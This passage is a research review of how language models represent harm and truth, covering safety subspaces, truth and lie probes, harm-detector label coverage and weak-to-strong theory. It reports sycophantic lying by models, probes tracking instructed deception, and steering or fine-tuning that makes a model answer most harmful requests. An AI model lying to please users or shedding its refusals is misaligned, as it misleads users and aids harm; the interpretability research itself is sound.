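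They took the update from safety and instruction training, meaning the change it made to a model's weights, split it into perpendicular directions and ranked these by size. Then they fine-tuned the models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update that lay along the largest of those directions. If those directions were specific to safety, they should matter for the harmful update but not for the maths one.

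In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the top quarter of directions preserved 43% of the improvement in maths and 46% of the increase in harmfulness, while a random quarter preserved 21% and 20%. The top directions therefore mattered about equally for both kinds of training. The results for Llama 2 7B support this less well. The top quarter preserved 36% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 10% for a random quarter, but 40% of the improvement in maths, compared with 30%. The maths figures are rough because the whole improvement was only 10 percentage points. The researchers also fine-tuned models on maths data that contained 20% harmful examples. When they removed the top alignment directions from the update, harmfulness and maths ability fell together.

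They also measured directly how far the main directions of different updates overlap. For each update, they kept the largest directions that together reach a chosen share of the energy (the total squared size). They then compared every direction in one set with every direction in the other:

overlap = (sum of all the squared cosine similarities) / (number of directions in the smaller set)

The overlap is 0 when the two subspaces are at right angles and 1 when the smaller lies inside the larger. For random subspaces, the expected overlap is the number of directions in the larger set divided by the number of dimensions in the full space. With sets of 100 and 200 directions in 4,096 dimensions, it is 200/4,096, or about 0.05.

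All the pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. But in the aligned models, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most, whereas a safety subspace should have made the harmful and alignment updates overlap most. Similarly, in the activations of some models, harmful prompts from one dataset overlapped more with maths problems than with harmful prompts from another dataset.

### Large directions and small sets of weights

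The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because the overlap measure depends on the directions with the most energy and can miss a small harm signal. Suppose activations vary along ten shared directions with a standard deviation of 10 each. Harmful prompts average 3 along an eleventh direction and harmless prompts average 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The eleventh direction accounts for less than 1% of the energy in the harmful prompts. With a threshold of 95%, the measure keeps only the ten shared directions for both sets, so their overlap is 1. Yet a cutoff of 1.5 on the eleventh direction sorts more than 99% of the prompts correctly.

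Orgad and colleagues chose individual weights for their effect on harmful answers and excluded those that ordinary tasks need. A few tens of thousands of weights scattered through a model could strongly affect harmful answers while making up a negligible part of an update's energy, so Ponkshe and colleagues' method could easily miss them.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that adding or removing a direction at a given layer can control refusal. They dispute the stronger assumption that a stable safety subspace exists and that developers can edit or protect it without affecting usefulness. Their results are good evidence against using the largest directions in this way, but they don't show that safety isn't linearly separable at all, because the probes in earlier sections linearly separate many harmful prompts from harmless ones.

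Model size may account for some of the remaining difference. Orgad and colleagues found that they couldn't separate harmful answers from general ability in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and that separating them in the 7B version significantly reduced general ability. The Qwen models that Ponkshe and colleagues studied have 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so both groups may be seeing the same entanglement in small models.

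### Necessary weights and the rest of the mechanism

Pruning shows that a model needs certain weights to write harmful answers as well as it did before, but not that those weights alone produce the answers. The models also kept their knowledge after pruning. Fine-tuning the pruned models on a few harmful examples partly restored their ability to write harmful answers, although many of the new answers had the right format but little useful content. At the time of the talk, Orgad did not know whether this retraining rebuilt the same weights or created another way to produce harmful answers.

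A model could use the same weights to write different kinds of harmful answers and still use separate signals, such as category residuals, to help it recognize hate speech or sexual content. The pruning experiments don't show whether this happens, because Orgad and colleagues tested recognition on all harmful requests together.

When labels cover fraud but not malware, training against harmful answers about fraud could also reduce harmful answers about malware if it changes the weights they share. The experiments on emergent misalignment make this plausible, since the effects of training on one kind of bad advice spread through weights that other kinds also use. But a detector trained on the same fraud labels could still miss malware, as in the toy model.

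## Is truth represented by one direction or many?

Research since 2023 has complicated the view that language models represent truth along one clean direction. Truth is the usual example of a concept represented this way, so it is the natural comparison for harm. If truth had one direction and harm had many, labels for a few kinds of examples might be enough for truth but not for harm.

### The first truth directions

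For *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote short statements that are plainly true or false, about things like which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. They ran the statements through Meta's Llama 2 models and plotted the activations along their two directions of greatest variation. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, true and false statements separated along a line.

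The direction separating true from false statements was often, but not always, the same across datasets. In the 13B model, the direction for statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction for the same statements with "not" inserted. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13B model and the same in the 70B model.

A signal that tracks truth in one dataset can track falsehood in another, which would explain these mismatches. "Beijing" and "China" often occur together, so a signal for close association also tracks truth in statements about cities. Adding "not" reverses this, because the false statement is now the one that pairs Beijing with China. Training on statements and their opposites should cancel this effect, and it did improve transfer to other datasets. In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of number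 comparison were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations.

Marks and Tegmark also steered the models along these directions and measured the effect on a scale where 1 means that the steered model judges a false statement to be true as confidently as it does a true one. In the 13B model, a difference-in-means direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85. But a direction that only separated likely from unlikely wording scored 0.70, so a large part of the steering effect didn't require a truth signal.

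Negation has remained the main difficulty. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports that, in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. A direction that combined both kinds scored 0.954 on the negated statements. This fits a 2024 proposal by Bürger and colleagues that representing truth takes two dimensions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a statement is negated.

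The failures may come from the model rather than the probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negations. The probes failed on all six topics in the 7B Llama 2 models, but beat chance on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. A probe can beat chance and still make many errors, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

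Bao and colleagues also ran a control that most harm studies lack. Their probes scored 1.0 on a trained Llama model but only 0.50 to 0.58 on one with random weights. Maruyama and Pace's harm detectors scored very high even on an untrained model. True and false statements can share nearly all their words, so the evidence for a truth signal is better controlled than the evidence for a harm signal.

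### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Some studies found truth probes that transferred widely, while others found that probes for different tasks were almost at right angles to each other. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both findings can be correct because a model has some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between.

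They tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B with statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as that a triangle has three sides
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as what follows from two premises
- fictional, such as that Peter Pan can fly
- ethical, about whether an action is wrong

They added two kinds of lying. One was sycophantic lying, in which a model gives up its own answer to please the user. They first recorded the model's answers to science and maths questions. They then asked again, this time as an invented expert who endorsed a different answer, and the model switched to that answer 8.5% of the time. Each lie has an honest counterpart with the same question and user biography, in which the user endorses the model's original answer.

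The other was expectation-inverted lying, in which the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects a falsehood, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie.

Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Reversing its labels would give about 0.72, so it had probably learned literal truth in part, with the sign flipped. Ying and colleagues also cite *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) as evidence that when a model is instructed to deceive, a probe's output matches the answer the instructions call for rather than the facts.

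A single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each domain as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists but that training on one domain fails to find it.

That is weaker evidence for a common signal than it may seem. A probe pointing between two separate directions can detect both even if the model has no signal that they share, as in the toy model of fraud and malware. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility. The joint probe also needed labelled lies of each kind. A developer with labels for all five kinds of truth and none for sycophancy would have ended up with a detector that barely beats guessing on sycophancy, which is the same problem as leaving out a harm category.

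### A better measure of how alike two probes are

Ordinary cosine similarity was a poor guide to which probes would transfer. Ying and colleagues replaced it with Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which takes account of how the test activations vary:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much they vary in every direction. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the activations varied equally in every direction, it would equal the ordinary cosine similarity between a and b.

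Suppose activations consist of two numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) both give scores that depend almost entirely on the first number, because the second hardly varies. Their Mahalanobis similarity is therefore 0.998, although their ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8 makes them look almost opposite. Real activations also vary much more along some directions than others. In the 70B model, they have 8,192 entries but vary mainly along fewer than 200 directions.

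For each pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues compared a probe trained on the first with a reference probe trained on the second. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis similarity between the two probes accounted for 98% of the variation in how well the first probe performed on the second dataset (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for a fit on cosine similarity.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for the close fit, with a proof for balanced data with bell-shaped scores. Let d be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, in standard deviations. The probe's AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the reference probe is nearly perfect, the Mahalanobis similarity is about d/√(4 + d²).

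| Gap between true and false scores (d) | AUROC | Mahalanobis similarity to a near-perfect reference probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Similarity and AUROC rise and flatten together, and each extra 0.1 of similarity corresponds to roughly 0.06 more AUROC. The 0.98 figure is therefore weaker evidence about truth than it looks, since both quantities measure how well one probe sorts the test data. It is also of little use for forecasting, because training the reference probe requires labels from the new domain, which a developer with incomplete labels doesn't have.

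The choice of similarity measure matters for interpreting the harm studies, which mostly used cosine similarity or other unweighted comparisons. Two harm directions at a wide angle could sort prompts almost identically, as Llorente-Saguer's two detectors did at 73 degrees. Directions at a small angle could also sort them differently if they differ along a direction in which activations vary a lot.

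### General and specific directions

Whether or not a probe transfers well across domains, the model may have both general and domain-specific truth directions. Ying and colleagues therefore looked for both. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain, and later ones also worked across domains. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and trained probes on each domain separately. Most of the resulting directions were accurate in their own domain and near chance in the others.

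In a second test, Ying and colleagues erased only the information that a linear probe could use to judge one kind of truth. Probes retrained on the other kinds still worked perfectly in their own domains, but they now transferred to some domains and failed on others, depending on what had been erased. When the researchers fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, most of the information was shared by groups of three to six domains, and little was common to every domain or confined to one.

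The most specific directions may reflect quirks of wording rather than truth. A language model wrote most of the true and false statements, and a quirk in one dataset could separate them there and nowhere else. Steering helps to check this, because a direction that captured only such a quirk would be unlikely to improve the model's answers elsewhere.

Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the probability it gave the correct answer to the probability it gave a wrong answer of the same type. The domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average (0.05 in log terms), and the general direction lowered it by about 7% (0.07). The sycophancy direction, though domain-specific, lowered the ratio more than the general direction did.

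This suggests that specific directions work better for changing behaviour, but the effects are small, and directions derived from factual statements are naturally suited to factual questions. The ranking might be different in a test on sycophantic answers.

### What post-training changes

Ying and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Post-training therefore seems to make models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The change is less certain in the Qwen models, where it appeared only under a stronger penalty on large probe weights.

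Post-training barely changes the direction for plain facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained truth probes on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and applied them to the chat version. The probes' accuracy was within four percentage points of that of probes trained on the chat version.

Du and colleagues used the same difference-in-means method on refusal and got the opposite result. Ablating the chat model's refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, but ablating the base model's direction left them at 95%. This fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that OLMo 3's refusal direction is largely new after safety training. However, refusal and harm are different signals, and all the study's harmful prompts came from a single dataset.

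### Dependence on layer, task and wording

Even for simple facts, the truth direction depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes for statements about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4 on, but in layers 4 to 10 they scored false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC near 0. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

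At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. The two-dimensional account of truth may therefore describe a stage in the model's processing rather than its final representation.

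Probes also transfer poorly to harder tasks. One task was to determine whether two cities are both in a given country, and a harder one was to determine how many of five cities are. A probe trained on the easier task scored 0.57 on the harder one, while a probe trained on the harder task itself scored 0.82. The model could apparently judge the harder statements to some extent, but the signal wasn't along the direction learned from the easier task. The harder statements were also longer, which could account for part of the failure.

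Instructions also change the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the probe directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without it. Judged by cosine similarity, these look like different representations, but transfer between them suffered badly only at some layers. The question also improved other transfers. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic generalized only weakly to simple facts without the question, but scored 0.96 with it.

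Truth probes also handle unfamiliar wording poorly. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested them on statements altered to look less like pretraining text, and argues that truth representations depend on superficial resemblance to that text.

The choice of token can make truth look simpler than it is. Vicidomini compared a full linear probe with a single axis, the direction along which pairs of true and false statements differ most. When every statement ended in a full stop and the activation was read there, the probe beat the axis by 0.094 on average across six models. Reading the last word instead shrank the gap to 0.016, because the axis then mostly reflected which word it was. A similar effect may explain why the harm probes of Shah and colleagues were nearly identical. A linear probe also reads a single direction, though a better chosen one, so the gap does not measure how many dimensions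 represent truth.

Language models may not represent "true" and "false" as exact opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested true statements, false statements, and statements about invented places, medicines and words, which a model has no basis for calling true or false. They trained one probe to pick out true statements from everything else and another to pick out false ones, in each of 16 models. If the statements about invented things lay between true and false on a single line, the two probe directions should be opposites, with a cosine similarity of −1. The directions were noticeably less opposed than that, and the most accurate probes were the least opposed.

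The averages for true and false statements always define a single line, so it takes a third group to reveal an extra dimension. Statements that are neither true nor false appear to lie off that line. Because these statements contain made-up names, their distance from the line could partly reflect unfamiliar words.

### When steering towards truth weakens refusal

Truth and refusal are linked inside a model. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found a direction in Llama 3 8B associated with false answers and steered the model away from it. Mild steering raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA from 14.4% to 15.6% and the share of harmful AdvBench requests it answered from 0.8% to 2.2%. At the strongest setting, accuracy reached 26.1% and the model answered 74.8% of the harmful requests. Two published methods for making models more truthful also weakened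 refusal.

Strong steering can disrupt refusal by damaging the model generally. But accuracy was still rising at these settings, so general damage is probably not the whole explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the effect to attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention, because some heads affect both false answers and refusals. Disrupting shared heads also made the model answer harmful requests more often.

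However, Arditi and colleagues found that ablating the refusal direction lowers scores on TruthfulQA. If truth and refusal were simply opposed, ablating it would raise them.

### Truth and harm compared

| | Truth | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part | One probe trained by Ying and colleagues works in every domain | One line nearly fits Shah and colleagues' 55 harm probes, though prompt style may explain much of this |
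| Specific parts | Some directions work in one domain, and many serve a group of domains | Park and colleagues' category residuals change judged harm, mainly for adult content and hate |
| Transfer | Good among five kinds of truth, near chance on two kinds of lying | Pruning weights for one category reduces harmful answers in others, but detectors can miss new harmful prompts |
| Effect of post-training | Plain facts stay put, and sycophantic lying moves away | Most harm directions stay put, and those for privacy and hate speech move closer to general harm |

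Truth and harm both have general directions and specific ones, so the contrast between unified truth and fragmented harm doesn't hold. Truth seemed to have one direction when researchers studied statements about cities and Spanish words, but it began to split into several when they added negation, arithmetic and lying. Refusal and harm also seemed unified when researchers pooled their prompts. How many directions a concept appears to have depends heavily on how broadly researchers define it.

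The proportions may still differ, but nobody seems to have measured several kinds of truth and several categories of harm with one method in one model. Du and colleagues came close by using one method for truth and refusal, but they didn't separate kinds of harm.

The cone search gives another partial comparison. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) adapted Wollschläger and colleagues' method to true and false statements in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models. In the larger models, it found five-dimensional cones in which nearly every sampled direction could switch the model's answer. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate fell from 100% in two dimensions to 27% in five. Refusal cones show a similar pattern.

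We can learn little from that resemblance about kinds of truth or harm. Yu and colleagues restricted the answers to "Yes" and "No", so a direction that just pushed the model towards "Yes" would have passed their test. They also used only three topics, and a cone's dimension reflects the number of ways to control an answer rather than the number of signals for different domains.

A fair comparison of harm and truth would train the same probes at the same layers of one model, using Park and colleagues' matched pairs for 11 harm categories and Ying and colleagues' datasets for the kinds of truth and lying. The transfer scores and Mahalanobis similarities would show which concept has the larger shared part. For now, the best-controlled evidence of a shared direction is for plain factual truth, and neither concept as a whole is a single direction.

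Truth and harm may also split in different places. The sharpest split found so far for truth is between false statements and lies told to please a user. Park and colleagues' results suggest that harm may split between offensive content, such as hate speech, and practical wrongdoing, such as fraud and malware. If so, labels for fraud would be more informative about malware than about hate speech.

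## Theory: how many harm categories must the labels cover?

Labels for some harms can help with others only as far as a language model represents the harms similarly. A small mathematical model makes that relationship exact, and published theory on weak-to-strong generalization helps show where it could go wrong. The mathematical model is an illustration made for this reference, and nobody has fitted it to a real language model. Its percentages show how the quantities depend on one another and don't predict any system's accuracy.

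### A small model of label coverage

Suppose that harmful prompts in category c have activations that average

a·g + b·u_c

and that harmless prompts on the same topic average the negative of this. The direction g is common to every category, and u_c belongs to category c alone. All of these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so a and b are the strengths of the shared and specific signals. Individual prompts scatter around their average with standard deviation σ in every direction.

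The harm directions of two categories overlap only in the shared part, so their cosine similarity is a²/(a² + b²). This is 0.2 when a = 1 and b = 2, and 0.8 when a = 2 and b = 1.

Now suppose a developer has correct labels for m categories, with equally many examples of each, and computes one difference-in-means direction. Every category contributes the same shared part, so averaging leaves it intact. Each category's own part appears in only one of the m terms, so it shrinks to b/m:

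w = a·g + (b/m)·(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_m)

The actual difference is twice as long, which doesn't matter for a direction. The length of w is L = √(a² + b²/m). A detector classifies a prompt as harmful if its reading on w is above zero. Once w has length 1, harmful prompts in a covered category have an average reading of L. Those in an uncovered category share only g with w, so they average a²/L. The accuracies are therefore

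accuracy on a covered category = Φ(L/σ) = Φ(√(a² + b²/m)/σ)

accuracy on an uncovered category = Φ(a²/(σL)) = Φ(a²/(σ√(a² + b²/m)))

Here Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. It is 0.50 at 0, 0.84 at 1 and 0.98 at 2.

The table uses σ = 1 and three levels of similarity. In all three, a² + b² = 5, so each category is equally easy to detect from its own labels.

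| Categories with labels (m) | Similarity 0.2: covered | Similarity 0.2: uncovered | Similarity 0.5: covered | Similarity 0.5: uncovered | Similarity 0.8: covered | Similarity 0.8: uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 87% | 99% | 96% |
| 2 | 96% | 72% | 97% | 90% | 98% | 97% |
| 4 | 92% | 76% | 96% | 92% | 98% | 97% |
| 11 | 88% | 80% | 95% | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| Very many | 84% | 84% | 94% | 94% | 98% | 98% |

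Labelling more categories of harm helps the detector catch unseen ones because it reduces the weight on what is specific to each labelled category. With fraud labels alone, most of w can point along fraud's own direction, which carries no information about malware and only adds noise on malware prompts. Adding categories also lowers accuracy on fraud, because fraud's own direction is a useful signal there and all the categories have to share a single direction.

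Accuracy on an unseen category cannot exceed Φ(a/σ), the accuracy of a detector that reads g alone, however many categories the labels cover. The labels need to cover fewer categories to get close to this limit when the similarity is higher. For an unseen category's average reading to reach 90% of its maximum, the labels must cover 18 categories at a similarity of 0.2, five at 0.5 and two at 0.8.

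Published taxonomies have around ten categories, so at a similarity of 0.2, labeling each additional category would still help until a developer had covered them all. Joad and colleagues found similarities above 0.8 among three safety categories. At that level, labels could cover far fewer categories, but the shared harmless prompts probably inflate these similarities.

### Uneven coverage

Real label sets rarely have equal numbers of each harm. If category c makes up a share p_c of the examples, its own part of w is b·p_c, and accuracy on an unseen category is the same as if the labels covered 1/Σp_c² equal categories. Suppose 70% of the labels concern fraud and three other categories have 10% each. The sum of squares is 0.52, so the detector generalizes to unseen categories as if it had been trained on 1.9 equal ones. At a similarity of 0.2, accuracy is 98% on fraud, 79% on each of the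 three small categories and 72% on unseen ones. The detector therefore does little better on the small categories than a detector trained on four equal categories does on harms it has never seen (76%).

The balance of groups can also differ between the supervisor's training data and the student's. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied data with a majority and a minority group, such as photographs of birds against their usual and unusual backgrounds. They separately varied the minority's share in the data that trained the weak supervisor and in the data that the supervisor labelled for the student. In their theory, a student with enough weakly labelled examples always beats its supervisor when the two shares match. As the shares diverge, the student's advantage shrinks by an amount roughly proportional to the square of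 the difference, and can disappear.

Experiments on four image datasets mostly fit this. When the supervisor had seen few minority examples, training the student on a more balanced set reduced the gain. This is a little surprising because balanced data usually help, but the extra minority examples are the ones the supervisor is most likely to mislabel.

By analogy, a developer whose supervisor knows fraud well can't fix the label set just by having the supervisor label more malware. The analogy is loose because the theory assumes that one rule determines the correct answer in both groups, which may not be true of harm.

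### A separate detector for each category

The trade-off comes from allowing only one direction. A developer could instead compute a separate direction for each labelled category, a·g + b·u_c. Each detector would then be 99% accurate on its own category at every level of similarity in the table, however many other categories the labels cover.

We still need a rule for deciding which detector applies to a prompt. Suppose the similarity is 0.2 and the labels cover four categories. A simple rule that flags a prompt when any of the four detectors scores above zero wrongly flags about 64% of all harmless prompts, because each detector wrongly flags 33% of the harmless prompts from other categories. Raising the threshold to its best value increases accuracy to about 88%, which is below the 92% of the single pooled direction. The best possible rule weighs the evidence for harm from every detector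 against the evidence for harmlessness. It is at least as accurate as the pooled direction, but its boundary is curved.

Fine-tuning the whole model can teach it such a rule, so the accuracy lost on covered categories may be avoidable in practice. This does not help with unseen categories, because a fraud detector is still only 67% accurate on malware, and no combination of the four detectors contains the direction for a fifth category.

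### Labels that are wrong

So far every label has been correct. Now suppose the supervisor mislabels a random fraction ε of the prompts, regardless of category. The prompts it labels harmful then average (1 − ε) times the true harmful average plus ε times the harmless one, so the difference between the two averages is multiplied by 1 − 2ε and keeps its direction. With 20% errors, the difference is 60% as large, and the developer needs about 2.8 times as many examples to estimate the direction equally well. With that many examples, the student does as well as if the labels were correct. At a similarity of 0.2 with four categories, it is 92% accurate on the covered harms although its supervisor is only 80% accurate, which is a simple case of weak-to-strong generalization.

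A blind spot is more damaging. Suppose the supervisor labels one of the m categories backwards and the rest correctly. The backwards category cancels the shared part of one other category, and its own part enters w with the wrong sign:

w ∝ (m − 2)·a·g + b·(sum of the other categories' u) − b·u_backwards

The reading of a harmful prompt from the backwards category is then proportional to (m − 2)a² − b². The student gets that category right, in the sense of doing better than chance, only if

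(m − 2)a² > b²

In terms of the cosine similarity ρ, m must exceed 1 + 1/ρ. The labels need to cover at least seven categories when ρ is 0.2, four when it is 0.5 and three when it is 0.8.

Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee high accuracy on the backwards category. At a similarity of 0.2, accuracy is 33% with four categories, 55% with seven and 67% with eleven. At 0.8, it is 94% with four.

If the developer had left out the category that the supervisor labeled backwards, the three remaining categories would have given 74% on it at a similarity of 0.2. So wrong labels can be much worse than missing ones, and the difference is largest for categories that share little.

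Few supervisors will mislabel every example in a category. If the supervisor mislabels a fraction ε of one category, the student still gets that category right as long as 2ε − 1 < (m − 1)ρ. With four categories and a similarity of 0.2, the supervisor would have to mislabel more than 80% of the category for the student to learn it backwards. A supervisor that guesses at random on one category therefore does much less damage than one that consistently mislabels it.

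### Which mistakes a student copies

The single-direction student corrects a blind spot because it can't fit the systematic mistake in the labels. A student with a separate detector for each category could fit the mistake perfectly, and would reproduce the reversed category's labels. Its extra flexibility would help if the labels were correct.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved a general version of this for students that are linear in their labels and trained on squared error. Such a student inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value for training. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

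They also proved that unlabelled data can't always show which supervisor should get more weight. Two supervisors can make the same predictions in two hypothetical cases where the correct answers differ, and so do the best weights. A limited number of correct labels can determine the weights, and the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are rather than on the size of the student's representation. If a developer uses different supervisors for different harms, a small set of trustworthy labels for comparing them may be more useful than extensive agreement between them.

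Other theories also attribute the student's gain to something that stops it from copying the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the student's greater capacity, stronger or different regularization (a penalty that keeps a model simple) and early stopping as the usual candidates. It adds a case in which teacher and student are equally capable, but the student has too few examples to reproduce the teacher exactly.

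Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, come closest to addressing the coverage question. They call a student's success on inputs that its teacher left unlabelled "coverage expansion". They assume that the unlabelled inputs have many neighbours with correct labels and that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. A student that gets an unlabelled input wrong then tends to get its labelled neighbours wrong too, which training discourages.

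They tested this on film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence model. On the reviews the rule left unlabelled, the student's worst error rate over five runs was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. Guessing would give 50%. A student that only counts words could fit the rule perfectly by relying on those two words, and would learn nothing about other reviews.

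The result is encouraging, but the gap in the experiment was easier to cross than the gap between harm categories. Its neighbours were paraphrases, and a paraphrase can add or remove the word "horrible" without changing the topic. A paraphrase of a malware request is still a malware request, so paraphrasing never connects it to the fraud labels. The theory allows other kinds of neighbour, such as prompts with similar activations. But the cosine similarities were supposed to show whether fraud and malware prompts are close in that sense.

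### Predicting the gap from two models' representations

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a formula for how far weak labels hold a student back. It compares two versions of the strong model, one trained on weak labels and the other on correct ones, and predicts the average squared difference between their outputs:

predicted gap ≈ ‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

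Here y is the list of correct labels for the n training examples. The matrix P_w keeps the part of any such list that the weak model can produce from its main features, and P_s does the same for the strong model. So (I − P_w)y is what the weak model gets wrong, and applying P_s to it keeps only the mistakes that the strong model can represent, which are the ones it copies.

In their worked example, the strong model has a feature equal to the correct label. The weak model's feature is a noisy version in which a share η of the variance comes from the label. The weak model's error is 1 − η, and the student's is (1 − η)². With η = 0.6, the error falls from 0.4 to 0.16, which closes 60% of the gap to a perfect student. The student fits the weak labels almost exactly during training, but the noise it memorizes lies outside its main features and has almost no effect on new data.

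The formula also applies when the weak model doesn't cover a harm category. If half the prompts are about fraud and half are about malware, with labels of +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, a weak model that outputs the correct label for every fraud prompt and 0 for every malware prompt has an average squared error of 0.5.

- If the strong model has separate features for fraud and malware, P_s keeps the whole mistake and the predicted gap is 0.5. The student learns fraud and outputs 0 for malware, just like its supervisor.
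- If the strong model has one feature for harm, it can only scale that feature. It outputs +0.5 for harmful prompts and −0.5 for harmless ones in both categories, and the gap is 0.25. Since only the sign matters for classification, it gets every malware prompt right.

The strong model with separate features represents malware as well as the other one, but training on the labels never connects that representation to the task. This is probably the clearest theoretical reason to expect a trait with many separate parts to be harder to elicit than a single concept. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, reach a compatible conclusion by following training step by step in a linear model. In that model, the student filters out the noise in the teacher's training and recovers roughly what the teacher would have learned without it, but the gaps in what the teacher can represent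 remain.

Xue and colleagues also derived a score that needs no labels, the size of P_s(I − P_w), which bounds the gap for the worst possible labels. They tested it by holding the strong model fixed and varying the weak one, using 150 small transformers for predictions about molecules, then 22 sentence-embedding models and 28 language models for text tasks. The score correlated strongly with the student's error in all three setups, including the last, where they fine-tuned all of Qwen 7B. The theory assumes fixed features, so that last result is some evidence that the score is also useful when the features change.

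The score has settings to tune, though, and a correlation across supervisors can't show which harm category a particular supervisor will miss. To find that out, a developer would need to compute the gap for each category, which requires some correct labels in each.

### Eliciting one task at a time

The theories above mostly take the student's features as fixed. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student whose features change during training, and their set-up resembles a trait with many parts. The true reward for an answer x is a sum over K tasks:

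r(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + r₂(θ₂·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x)

Each task's contribution depends only on the reading along one direction, θ_k. The paper makes several assumptions about the two models:

- The strong model already knows, for each task, a subspace of s dimensions that contains θ_k, but not θ_k itself. The full space has d dimensions, many more than s.
- The strong model has a separate group of neurons for each task.
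- The weak teacher is a small network trained on one task, and its neurons point almost exactly along that task's direction.
- The strong model generates its own training inputs, nearly all of them within the target task's subspace.

Under these conditions, the strong model's neurons for the target task align with the right direction after about s^(3/2) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and this number doesn't depend on d. Training the weak model from correct labels takes about d^(p/2)·s^((p−2)/2) samples, where p measures how well hidden the direction is in the reward. In the paper's simulation, d = 1,024, s = 128 and p = 4, so the formulas give about 1,400 samples for the strong model and 130 million for the weak model. These formulas leave out constants. In the simulation, the strong model trained for 10,000 steps, after which its working neurons had an alignment of about 0.95 with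 the target direction.

The theory bounds how much the weak teacher can limit the student, but some limit remains. The teacher's errors and the share of inputs that fall outside the target subspace both restrict how precise the student's alignment can become.

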